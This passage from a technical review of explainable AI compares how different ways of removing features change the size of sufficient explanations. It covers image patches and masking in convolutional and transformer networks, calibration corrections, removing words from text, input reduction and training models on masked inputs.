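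Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured the effect on a larger scale. They extract rules from the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married", and permit only replacements that obey all the rules. They tested decision lists (ordered if-then rules), boosted trees and small binarised neural networks. On four well-known datasets, the average number of features in the smallest explanation changed as follows:

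| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| compas | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

The reductions range from about 10% to 60%, and in one case the smallest explanation went from 17 features to 2. The model stays the same and the search uses exact solvers, so this is one of the cleanest measurements of how a removal rule affects size. Explanations from other methods also pass the test more often. For SHAP, the share of correct explanations rises from 49–73%, depending on the model, to 92–95%.

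However, the rules may be too strict. Yu and colleagues extract an average of nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, even with a limit on rule length, and the average rule fails on almost 1% of unseen records. If those averages hold for a typical dataset, a new record breaks nearly 20 rules on average. The violations may cluster in a few odd records, but the rules together probably exclude some real people as impossible. Excluding real inputs makes the measured sizes smaller than they would be under a test that permits every input that can occur.

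Small explanations of this kind can also consist of features that count against the decision, as Yu and colleagues' own counterexample shows. A model takes three yes-or-no features a, b and c and answers 1 if at least two of them are 1. For the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, the natural explanation is {a, b}. Now suppose that in the data, a and b are both 1 whenever c is 0. Under this constraint, {c} alone is sufficient. The value c = 0 counts against an answer of 1 in the model, but it becomes the entire explanation because it implies that a and b are both 1.

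Gorji and Rubin found something similar in noughts and crosses. They trained a decision tree to recognise finished games that X has won, and looked at a board with three Xs in the top row. When they allowed only boards that can arise in legal play, one sufficient subset was three blank squares and an O. With those squares blank, O has had too few moves to win and the board isn't full, so X must have won. The subset is sufficient more because of the rules of the game than because of anything the tree detects on the board.

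No short list of rules defines a realistic photograph, so *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) assumes that a second model, a detector, classifies inputs as realistic or not. A set S is then sufficient if the decision stays the same under every replacement that the detector classifies as realistic. The paper's example is a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. Some pixels of a 0 may be sufficient when only images of digits are allowed, but fail the unrestricted test because the tree outputs "1" when the other pixels show part of a cat.

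The measured size now depends on how strict the detector is. A detector that accepts everything gives the unrestricted worst case. One that accepts only the original image makes the empty set sufficient, since no accepted replacement can change the decision. A stricter detector can reduce the minimum size but never increase it, so two studies of the same classifier could report different sizes just because they used different detectors.

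A detector also makes the search harder. For an ordinary decision tree, finding a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed takes only polynomial time, but Amir and colleagues prove that it becomes NP-hard once the test has to ignore unrealistic images. Telling realistic images from unrealistic ones can be much harder than telling a 0 from a 1, and that difficulty carries over to finding the explanation.

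## Removing image regions without a replacement value

Inpainting, sampling and worst-case tests all replace the removed pixels with something else. Some networks can instead compute an answer from only part of an image. Vision transformers can do this with almost no changes, and researchers have adapted convolutional networks to work similarly. Another approach keeps the black patches and corrects the network's output afterwards.

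### How a transformer leaves out a patch

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter multiplies the values in its window, often 3 × 3 positions, by learned weights and adds up the results, so it needs a number at every position.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 16 × 16 gives 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that describes its content, and adds a positional encoding that records where the patch was. An extra class token collects information for the final answer. In each layer of self-attention, token i then takes a weighted average over all tokens:

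new zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

Here vⱼ is the content of token j and sᵢⱼ is a score for its relevance to token i. The sums can run over any number of tokens. To remove a patch, a program can delete its token after adding the positional encodings, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. It can also set sᵢⱼ to minus infinity for every removed token j, which makes that token's weight zero. According to *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022), setting the scores this way gives the same output as using only the kept tokens, as long as the prediction comes from the class token.

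*LibraGrad* (2024) gives another reason, besides the known problems with painting patches black, to delete their tokens instead. The network may store intermediate results in a patch's token, and it can still do so when the patch is black.

Deleting tokens makes the unit of measurement coarser. One 16 × 16 patch is 0.5% of the image, so no non-empty subset can be smaller. The unit is larger in Qwen2-VL, a model that processes both images and text and merges neighbouring patches in groups of four, so *SpurLens* (2025) can only drop blocks of 28 × 28 pixels. If a mask removes any part of a block, the whole block is dropped. Under this rule, keeping only the scattered pixels that Carter and colleagues found on ImageNet would leave few tokens or none, so a search has to work with whole patches from the start.

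### Black patches and dropped patches

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They removed 16 × 16 patches step by step, painting them black for the ResNet and dropping the corresponding tokens for the transformer. They tested three removal orders, which were random, most salient first and least salient first. The saliency scores always came from a ResNet-50, so both networks lost the same patches.

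Black patches pushed the ResNet's predictions towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image black, its predictions were largely unrelated to the content. They also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, so the loss of important content can't be the main reason for the changes. The transformer's predictions mostly stayed the same even with large parts of the image missing, and when one did change, the new class was usually related to the old one.

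The same contrast appeared on photographs with several labelled objects. The researchers removed the people from 21,634 images and checked which other objects each model predicted. These predictions changed less for the transformer than for the ResNet.

In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) blacked out random image patches and found that a ResNet-50's accuracy averaged 18% over all amounts of masking, from none to the full image. They cite earlier work in which vision transformers reached up to 60% accuracy with 80% of the image black.

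Those transformers were given black patches, so part of their advantage comes from the network rather than from dropping tokens. Jain and colleagues confirm this by showing that a ViT-S given black patches has much less bias than the ResNet. Dropping the tokens instead reduces the bias further. Their main comparison changes both the network and the removal rule, so it overstates the effect of the rule.

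Other colours don't solve the ResNet's problem. The dataset mean, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel gave similar results to black. Blur caused less bias, but the researchers could still roughly guess the class of a completely blurred photograph.

#### The effect on LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", scores the regions of an image by removing them in random combinations. Jain and colleagues made 1,000 altered copies of each image, recorded the logit of the original class for each copy, and fitted a linear formula to the results:

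logit ≈ w₀ + w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ

where mᵢ is 1 if region i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight wᵢ is the region's score.

One experiment ran LIME with eight different colours for the missing regions and compared the top-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the patches agreed little more than random selections would. For the transformer with dropped tokens, they agreed perfectly, but only because no colour enters the computation, so the agreement doesn't show that the explanations are correct.

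A second test removed the top-scoring patches and counted how many predictions changed. On the ResNet, removing the patches its own explanations scored highest changed no more predictions than using explanations from a transformer, explanations from another ResNet or random explanations. On the transformer, using its own explanations changed the most predictions. The ResNet's explanations might still contain useful information that the test can't detect, since it also uses black patches.

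#### What this implies for size

Jain and colleagues didn't measure sufficient subsets, so any effect on their size is an inference. Blacking out patches, compared with dropping tokens, should make the subsets larger for most classes and smaller for the few that black patches bias the model toward, such as "crossword puzzle". A search could avoid some of this bias by choosing masks that look less like a grid.

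A short list of tokens may also be an unfamiliar input for a transformer. A subset that covers 5% of the image leaves about ten tokens, while ordinary training uses all 196. To test whether dropping tokens affects the transformer in this way, Jain and colleagues retrained one with half of the patches missing, and the retrained model responded to missing patches much like the original. This is good evidence that dropping half of the patches does little harm, but weaker evidence about dropping 95%.

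Removing tokens also changes the attention weights, because they always add up to 1. Consider a simplified network that averages the scores of the patches it receives. Of 100 patches, 20 score 3 and 80 score −0.5, so the full image averages 0.2. Suppose the subset has to reach at least that average. If the other patches are dropped, one patch that scores 3 is enough. If they are replaced with a neutral fill that scores 0, the sum is still divided by 100, so the subset needs seven such patches. Dropping patches makes the measured subset smaller here, even though the network doesn't respond abnormally to any input. A real transformer learns how to weight patches and may behave differently.

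Balasubramanian and Feizi expect that dropping tokens makes a transformer insensitive to both the colour and the shape of the mask. This is certain for colour but less certain for shape, because the remaining tokens keep their positional encodings and the network could in principle use them to detect which regions are missing.

### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi adapted convolutional networks so that they process only the visible part of an image. Their method, layer masking, passes the mask through the network together with the image. At each convolution, the program does the following:

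1. It sets the values at all masked positions to zero.
2. It fills the masked positions next to the visible region with the average of their visible neighbours. It repeats this outwards until the border is as wide as the filter.
3. It applies the convolution to the result.
4. It updates the mask. A position in the output counts as visible if any position in its window was visible.

Near its end, the network averages each feature over the image. Layer masking divides this average by the visible share of the mask, so a small visible region produces values as large as those of a full image. The arithmetic is the same as in the example with 100 patches, so it could also make sufficient subsets smaller.

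For the ResNet-50, the average accuracy over all amounts of masking was:

| What goes first | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 16 × 16 patches | 18.1% | 24.0% | 57.7% |
| Most salient 16 × 16 patches | 34.0% | 37.4% | 48.4% |
| Random superpixels | 34.7% | 41.8% | 54.2% |

When removed patches are filled with black or grey, removing random patches does more damage than removing the most salient ones. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered black patches look like a maze, while the salient patches tend to lie together. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches does more damage, as one would expect if the content of the removed patches mattered more than their pattern.

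Most of layer masking's accuracy gain over grey replacement comes from step 2, which fills a narrow border with values computed from the kept pixels. Averaged over several ways of dividing and ordering the image, accuracy was 44.0% with grey, 45.0% with layer masking that left zeros in the border, and 56.0% with the full method. Layer masking therefore still relies on replacement values, though only in the border.

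The advantage also depends on how the network was trained. A ResNet-50 whose training images included grey areas averaged 72.3% with grey patches and 60.5% with layer masking.

#### The test with object-shaped masks

Blacking out the sunglasses in a photograph leaves a black region in the shape of sunglasses. To measure how much such outlines help a network, Balasubramanian and Feizi tested it on images with objects removed along their exact outlines. They then cut each mask into quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner of the image, and tested the network again. The rearranged mask covers the same area but no longer has the object's shape.

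When masked regions were filled with black or grey, accuracy on sunglasses and obelisks differed less between the two masks than it did with layer masking. This suggests that the network recognised these classes partly from the outline. Colour may also have helped, as sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. For some classes, such as T-shirts, the network was more accurate with the object-shaped mask than with the rearranged one.

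Black masks could also cause the network to misclassify images, often labeling a prairie grouse as a black grouse, and a bee-eater as a kite or a vulture.

Of the methods compared, layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with object-shaped masks and the highest with rearranged ones. The authors conclude that it depends least on the mask's shape. The low accuracy with object-shaped masks supports this more strongly than the high accuracy with rearranged masks, because rearranged masks leave parts of the object visible, and a method that makes better use of visible parts would score higher anyway.

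The outline of a removed region can serve as evidence for the model, but it doesn't count towards the size of a sufficient subset. Compared with layer masking, filling removed regions with black would make the measured subset smaller for sunglasses and probably larger for a prairie grouse. Both effects are inferred, because the experiment measured accuracy rather than subset size.

### Sizes measured inside the network

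*Activation-Deactivation*, whose measurements for four fixed masking values appear earlier, also measures subset sizes for layer masking and for its own method, ConvAD. Both work inside the network. Like layer masking, ConvAD passes a mask through the network. After each convolution, it calculates how much of each position's window was visible and sets the position to zero if none was. It doesn't fill the border, and its published steps don't rescale the final average.

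The ReX search produced these average sizes on 150 ImageNet photographs, with the requirement that a subset keep 90% of the original confidence:

| Network | Zero | Average | Layer masking | ConvAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.97% | 13.04% | 7.66% | 23.78% |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 17.40% | 17.35% | 19.21% | 26.70% |
| RegNetY | 6.29% | 6.70% | 15.11% | 15.92% |

Compared with replacing removed regions with zeros, layer masking gives smaller subsets for the ResNet but larger ones for the other two networks, more than doubling the size for the RegNet. So high accuracy under a removal rule doesn't reliably predict small subsets. ConvAD gives the largest subsets for all three networks. One reason may be that it doesn't rescale, so the zeros pull down the final average. But this can't be the only factor, because ConvAD and layer masking give almost the same size for the RegNet.

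The numbers for layer masking should be read with some caution. When LIME ranked the pixels, the average subset size for the ResNet was 4.7% at every threshold, from no minimum confidence up to 90%. This suggests that the first subset the program tried usually passed, in which case we can learn little from the average about the smallest sufficient subset. *Activation-Deactivation* also warns that a network with layer masking can give different outputs from the original network even when nothing is masked. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's formulas, masking nothing leaves every layer unchanged, so these differences probably come from the software.

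ConvAD provably matches the original network when every pixel is present. But a filter at the edge of a mask covers both kept and removed pixels, and ConvAD can't fully separate their effects. When the kept pixels are scattered, filters cover both kinds almost everywhere in the image.

The paper argues that ConvAD's larger subsets are better because they more often preserve the class when pasted onto other backgrounds. But larger subsets have an advantage in that test, and the paper itself dismisses good results from a variant of layer masking for that reason. Its argument that ConvAD finds different pixels is stronger. If ConvAD's subsets for the ResNet contained the ones found with zeros, their average sizes would imply a Dice overlap of about 0.63, but the highest average overlap between ConvAD's subsets and those found with any fixed value was 0.47.

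### Correcting the output

Sridhar and colleagues leave the black patches in place. They argue that missingness bias is often a superficial error in the network's output, and that a small correction to its logits can remove most of it. To measure the bias, they compare how often the network predicts each class with and without masking:

bias = Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of complete inputs that the network assigns to class c, and q_c is the same share for masked inputs. If a network classifies half of the complete scans as healthy but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.19. The measure can miss errors in individual predictions. If masking instead swapped every "healthy" and "tumour" prediction for these scans, each class would still have half of the predictions and the bias would be zero.

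The correction, MCal, replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. The network stays frozen. The fitting program adjusts W and b so that the corrected predictions on masked inputs match the network's uncorrected predictions on the complete inputs as closely as possible. This fitting problem is convex, so it has no poor local solutions, and fitting took at most five seconds in the runs with reported times. Since the bias grows with the amount of masking, the researchers recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate. They did so for masking rates in steps of 1/16 of the image, up to 15/16.

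They tested MCal on eight medical datasets:

- **images:** brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue, with a vision transformer
- **text:** two sets of medical exam questions, with the language model Llama 3.1
- **tables:** intensive-care records, breast cancer measurements and fetal heart recordings, with boosted trees

The chest X-rays gave the following results:

| Method | Bias |
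|---|---|
| Black patches, no correction | 0.170 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.165 |
| Attention masking, as in Jain and colleagues | 0.150 |
| Average colour instead of black | 0.097 |
| Retraining on masked images | 0.027 |
| MCal | 0.009 |

Temperature scaling can't change the top class, so it has no true effect on this measure, and the gap between 0.170 and 0.165 is probably noise from the random masks. In that case, attention masking is only a small improvement, even though it is equivalent to dropping tokens. Built-in support for missing values also failed on the breast cancer measurements, where it raised the bias from 0.102 to 0.213, while MCal lowered it to 0.00002. These results suggest that removing features without a replacement value isn't automatically neutral.

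Retraining did better than MCal on the brain scans. When MCal used one correction for all masking rates, it usually did worse than retraining, so much of its advantage comes from having a separate correction for each rate.

#### Whether the corrected output describes the original model

MCal takes only the logits as input, so it can't recover information the network has already lost. Its success therefore shows that the logits still contain a lot of information about the original prediction, which supports the view that the bias is partly superficial.

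MCal can change the top class, so a subset can be sufficient with MCal and insufficient without it. The researchers write that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier. The corrected network's accuracy is similar or better at every masking rate, but equal accuracy doesn't mean that two networks have the same sufficient subsets.

In the four-feature model, correcting the logit for removed features can change the size from 3 to 0 without changing the logit for the complete input. The input (2, 2, 2, 2) had size 3 with −1 as the replacement value. Adding 1 to the logit for each removed feature gives the same logits as replacement value 0, and the size falls to 2. Adding 2 gives the same logits as replacement value 1, and the size falls to 0. MCal would fit such a correction to the whole dataset, so the size for one scan would depend partly on the other scans.

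Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal improves the explanations that LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, give for brain scans. They score an explanation by how much confidence the network loses when only the k top-ranked features remain. This is close to measuring sufficiency at a fixed subset size, but a correction that gave every input the same probabilities would also get a perfect score. They didn't measure subset sizes, but if the correction counters the bias towards "healthy", it should give smaller subsets for tumours than uncorrected black patches do, and larger ones for healthy scans.

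Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, show that models systematically give unreliable probabilities for inputs altered by explanation methods. Predictions that meet a confidence threshold of 0.9 on masked images may therefore be correct much less than 90% of the time. MCal is designed to correct the shift between classes, and it fits its corrections to random masks. A search for small subsets selects unusual masks, often with more than 15/16 of the image removed, so these corrections may not suit the masks the search returns.

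## Removing words from text, and training models to expect gaps

Removing a word from a sentence can leave another ordinary sentence, sometimes with the opposite meaning, whereas removing part of a photograph usually leaves a visible gap. Language models, like vision transformers, process their input as a list of tokens (in text, words or pieces of words), so a researcher can either overwrite a token or leave it out.

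### Five ways to remove a word

Suppose a model classifies reviews as positive or negative, and the review is "The ending was not good". There are five common ways to remove "not":

| Removal rule | What the model receives | Position of "good" | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The ending was good" | fourth instead of fifth | an ordinary sentence, in this case |
| Mask token | a special symbol between "was" and "good" | fifth | common in the pretraining of models such as BERT, rare afterwards |
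| Zero embedding | a list of zeros between "was" and "good" | fifth | absent from ordinary training |
| Attention masking | "The ending was" and "good", with nothing in between | fifth | an unusual jump in the numbering |
| Averaging over substitutes | "The ending was very good", "The ending was so good" and others, one at a time | fifth | ordinary sentences |

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Attention masking gives the removed token a weight of zero, as it does in vision transformers.

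Deleting "not" from "The ending was not good" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. The model gets no sign that a word is missing, so it is right to confidently classify the remaining text as positive. Deleting "good" instead leaves the fragment "The ending was not". Replacing a word with a mask token marks where the word was, so the model can treat the sentence as incomplete.

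Keeping the original positions can cause problems too. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next word. If the only visible word is "the", in any position except the first, GPT-2's top prediction is another "the".

Averaging over likely substitutes can restore the removed evidence, as inpainting does in images. If "good" is removed from "The ending was not good", likely substitutes include "great", "satisfying" and "good" itself. Most of them make the review negative, so "not" alone may be sufficient under this removal rule but not under another.

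Recent papers still remove words in different ways. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces them with the padding token, which normally fills out short inputs, while *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses zero embeddings. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deleting words can produce unfamiliar inputs, which is why many programs substitute a baseline token that keeps the length stable.

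Zeroing embeddings and masking attention require control over the model's internals, so someone who can only send text to a commercial model has to delete words or replace them.

### Questions cut to one or two words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how short a text can become under deletion. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word as long as the model's answer stays the same. The importance of a word is the confidence that the model loses without it:

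importance of word i = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x without word i)

Here ŷ is the model's original answer. The program estimates this difference from gradients and follows up to five candidate deletions at a time to find shorter results.

The program cut a question about a paragraph on Nikola Tesla, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

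The researchers tested one recurrent network on each of three tasks. On SQuAD, the model answers a question from a paragraph. On SNLI, it predicts whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. On VQA, it answers a question about an image. The reduced texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA.

These numbers count only words in the questions and SNLI's second sentences, which the program shortened. It left the paragraphs, first sentences and images complete. The sufficient subset for the Tesla question is therefore "did" plus the whole paragraph, and a search that could also remove words from the paragraph would give a much larger total.

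Shortening the texts lowered people's score on SQuAD, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on VQA from 76.1% to 40.6%. When people chose between a reduced text and the same number of words picked at random, they split almost evenly on most tasks. This comparison controls for length, since any two-word question is hard to understand.

Feng and colleagues attribute the short texts to the models' overconfidence. In one example, a paragraph gives the places where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The program removes "Broncos" first, and from then on the question could refer to either team, but the model stays about 90% confident. The researchers also found similarly short texts throughout training, so overfitting in its later stages can't be the main cause.

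Some of the short texts may contain real evidence. When the researchers gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a network with a different architecture, it made the same prediction for 81.3% of them, compared with about a third expected by chance. Carter and colleagues' image subsets transferred much less well. SNLI's second sentences are known for wording that gives away the label without the first sentence, and both networks may have learned to use it. But both networks also saw the complete first sentence, and the researchers didn't test random words for comparison, so the 81.3% can't be attributed to the kept words alone.

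### Scores for explanations of a fixed size

Most later work on text measures confidence at a fixed size rather than the size itself. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two such scores, which DeYoung and colleagues had introduced:

sufficiency = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(only the selected tokens kept)

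comprehensiveness = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(the selected tokens removed)

They average sufficiency over selections of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. A low score is good because the selected tokens preserve the model's confidence, and a negative score means that the tokens raise it. For comprehensiveness, they remove the same percentages of tokens, and a high score is good.

A sufficiency score doesn't determine an explanation size. Suppose a model is 0.95 confident on the full text, and two explanations give the following results:

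| Tokens kept | Confidence, explanation A | Confidence, explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| **Sufficiency score** | **0.11** | **0.11** |

With a confidence threshold of 0.9, A needs 20% of the tokens and B needs 50%.

### The comparison of five removal rules

Hase and colleagues compared the five rules in the first table on two datasets, SNLI and SST-2 (short film reviews). They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each. Then they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, using the same masks for each rule, and measured how far accuracy fell. They treat a smaller fall as a sign that the input resembles the model's training data more closely.

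Attention masking and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best rule by a maximum that ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. On SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa. Averaging over substitutes was often more than ten points worse than the best rule.

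Averaging's result is surprising because its substitutes produce the most natural sentences, but the test put it at a disadvantage. For the other rules, the researchers drew ten random masks per text and took a majority vote of the predictions. Because averaging is slow, they used only one mask for it. With 80% of the tokens removed, ten masks together reveal about 89% of the text, compared with 20% for a single mask. Some of the ten-point gap may therefore come from the voting.

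The experiment measured accuracy, so its implications for subset size are indirect. Compared with a mask token, the likely effects are:

| Rule | Likely effect on the number of words needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | little change | similar accuracy, no measured sizes |
| Zero embedding | larger | lower accuracy, no measured sizes |
| Deletion | either direction, depending on the sentence that remains | mixed accuracy, no measured sizes |
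| Averaging over substitutes | smaller if the context makes the missing word predictable | reasoning only |
| Random words | larger | sizes from Bassan and colleagues' self-explaining networks |

The first three predictions assume that the search behaves like a random choice of words. But a search can exploit erratic responses, so the effect could be the opposite of the one predicted, particularly for zero embeddings. The subset sizes that the last row is based on may partly reflect the training settings.

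### What people expect an explanation to reflect

Hase and colleagues argue that, at least for a single trained model, the cause of a fall in confidence is unambiguous, because replacing the features changed the prediction. They reject the common objection that the fall may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. If the altered input had been familiar, the model would have been a different one, trained on different data.

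They therefore offer another argument, which uses a term from Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is socially misaligned if people expect it to convey one kind of information and it conveys another. The argument has three steps:

1. People expect an explanation to reflect how a model has learned to treat features as evidence.
2. On unfamiliar inputs, the model's output depends heavily on things it did not learn from the data, such as its random starting weights and the designer's settings.
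3. Explanations that use such inputs therefore depend on these things too, and people misunderstand what the explanations say about the model.

Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Removing the word leaves only the mask token, which never occurs as an input in training. Suppose two models trained with different seeds both assign "negative" a probability of 0.98 for the word "awful", but for the mask token alone, the first assigns it 0.9 and the second 0.3. The importance of "awful", measured as the drop in probability when it is removed, is then 0.08 in the first model and 0.68 in the second. With a threshold of 0.5, the explanation size is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

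Image experiments give the second step some support. Carter and colleagues trained two ResNet18s from different starting points, and the models classified most masked photographs differently. The first step is harder to establish. Hase and colleagues rely on how people usually describe these explanations, not on a survey, and they acknowledge that different groups may interpret them differently. For example, an engineer whose system receives damaged documents may want to know how the model responds to gaps, whether or not it learned that response from data.

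BERT learned to process the mask token in pretraining, so the token is also less foreign to it than the example suggests. However, a search for small subsets masks a far larger share of the tokens than pretraining does, which is usually only 12% or 15% according to Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They add that a model probably forgets the mask token when it later trains on complete texts.

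If a search finds that two words preserve a model's answer under a given rule for removing words, that is a fact about the model. The argument is only that those two words don't show what the model learned from its data.

### Counterfactual Training

Hase and colleagues propose to make gaps familiar during training, with a method they call Counterfactual Training. For each text in a training batch, the program does the following:

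1. It picks at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.
2. It chooses which tokens to keep at random and removes the others.
3. It adds this copy to the batch with the same label as the complete text.

Bassan and colleagues' sufficient subset training also shows the network masked inputs, but there the network selects the features itself.

Each training copy keeps the original label, even when the remaining words suggest a different one. If "not" is removed from "The ending was not good", the copy is still labeled "negative". Hase and colleagues defend this, arguing that a good model learns to use the visible words while allowing for what might be missing. Over many such copies, it learns how often a review is negative when the visible words include "good" and others are hidden.

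Training with random masks brings the method close to the average over likely values that Covert and colleagues favour. The best possible prediction for a masked text is the probability of the label given the visible words. If the model's probabilities on complete texts are correct, this probability equals that average, and no generative model is needed to compute it. Real models only approximate this probability.

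#### Accuracy and scores after training

In the comparison of removal rules, Counterfactual Training raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 percentage points. It also eliminated most of the differences between the rules for BERT on SNLI, the only combination tested. With 80% of the tokens removed, attention masking and zero embeddings still differed by 2.2 points. Averaging was too slow to include.

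The researchers then trained BERT on six datasets with and without the method, always using attention masking. On complete texts, accuracy was 0.7 points lower on average with the method. The change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points on Evidence Inference (medical trial reports) to a gain of 0.1 points on FEVER (fact checking).

To find the best explanations, they used a local search that starts from ten random masks. It repeatedly swaps kept tokens for removed ones and accepts a change if the score improves. These were the scores in percentage points:

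| Dataset | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, trained with gaps | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| SST-2 | −0.9 | 2.7 | 56.3 | 49.3 |
| BoolQ | −1.2 | −3.5 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| FEVER | −2.0 | −3.7 | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | −10.2 | −9.8 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Evidence Inference | −20.8 | −20.3 | 56.3 | 38.7 |

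BoolQ and MultiRC are datasets of questions about passages. Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, so the networks trained with gaps lost less confidence when important words disappeared. Sufficiency got clearly worse on SNLI and SST-2, got slightly better on BoolQ and FEVER, and hardly changed on the other two.

The SNLI and SST-2 results suggest that Counterfactual Training makes sufficient subsets larger at a given confidence threshold. An imperfect search is unlikely to explain the change on SST-2, because the researchers tried every possible selection on short reviews and got the same sufficiency scores. An SNLI input has about 24 tokens, so the 5% setting leaves two. A standard model can be very confident on two words, but training on such fragments reduces that confidence because they contain little information about the correct label.

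On the other four datasets, the search removed words only from the accompanying document, never from the question or claim. Evidence Inference documents are about 480 tokens long, so keeping just 5% still leaves about 24 tokens. These tests are less demanding, which may be why the scores changed less.

Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find selections that push confidence up or down. They warn against preferring standard models because those models' scores look better. The search method also makes a large difference to the scores. On standard SNLI models, LIME's sufficiency score was 20.0, worse than the 14.2 that the local search achieved on models trained with gaps.

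#### Whether this explains a different model

If a company already uses a standard model, Counterfactual Training explains a different model from the one people wanted to understand. Retraining changes the weights, so the two models may need different words. Hase and colleagues concede that a model for which the altered inputs were familiar would be a different model.

The objection fails if the company trains the model this way from the start and then deploys it, because the explained model and the deployed model are then the same. Training this way lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on average. By contrast, ROAR tests explanations by training new models on masked data, so it doesn't evaluate the deployed model. Madsen and colleagues explicitly require researchers to measure the model people actually use.

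A second weakness, which MCal shares, is that random masks are not the masks a search selects. Feng and colleagues' results show why this matters. To make their models less confident on fragments, they continued training with an added term:

Σ log f(correct answer | complete text) + λ Σ H(f(· | reduced text))

The program maximises this sum. H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when all answers are equally likely, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Training with fragments from input reduction raised the average length of the reduced texts from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. Accuracy on complete texts hardly changed. Training with random fragments of the same length didn't make the reduced texts longer.

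Some increase in length was to be expected, since the training directly penalised confidence on the shortest texts the search had found. Human preferences are a better sign of whether the words became more meaningful. People preferred the new SQuAD texts to random ones of equal length 62.8% of the time, up from 53.7%, but on VQA this figure stayed at about 62%.

Hase and colleagues considered training models on the selections an explanation method would return, but this could require a thousand times as many model runs. In small trials, such training sometimes gave scores similar to those of standard models. They suspect that it made the models less robust to gaps than training with random masks did.

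#### Checking whether the gaps have become familiar

Madsen and colleagues use a similar method with a wider range of masking rates. They leave half of each batch complete and mask anywhere from 0% to 100% of the tokens in the other half. They tested RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on average, though training took about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed for the larger version on two artificial tasks.

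With every token masked, only the length of the text remains, so a sensible model should do at least as well as one that always gives the most common answer. Ordinary RoBERTa models did worse than that, but the models trained with gaps did not. If 70% of the training texts are positive, a well-trained model should be about 70% confident in "positive" on a fully masked text. With a threshold of one half, every positive decision then has a sufficient subset of size 0.

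They also tested whether masked texts were familiar to the models. The test measures how unusual a model's internal activations on a text are compared with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. Explanation methods chose the masks in the tested texts, so the test covered more than random gaps. With few exceptions, only the models trained with gaps passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that an input is familiar, but it is better evidence than the mere fact that the training included gaps. The researchers didn't measure the size of sufficient subsets.

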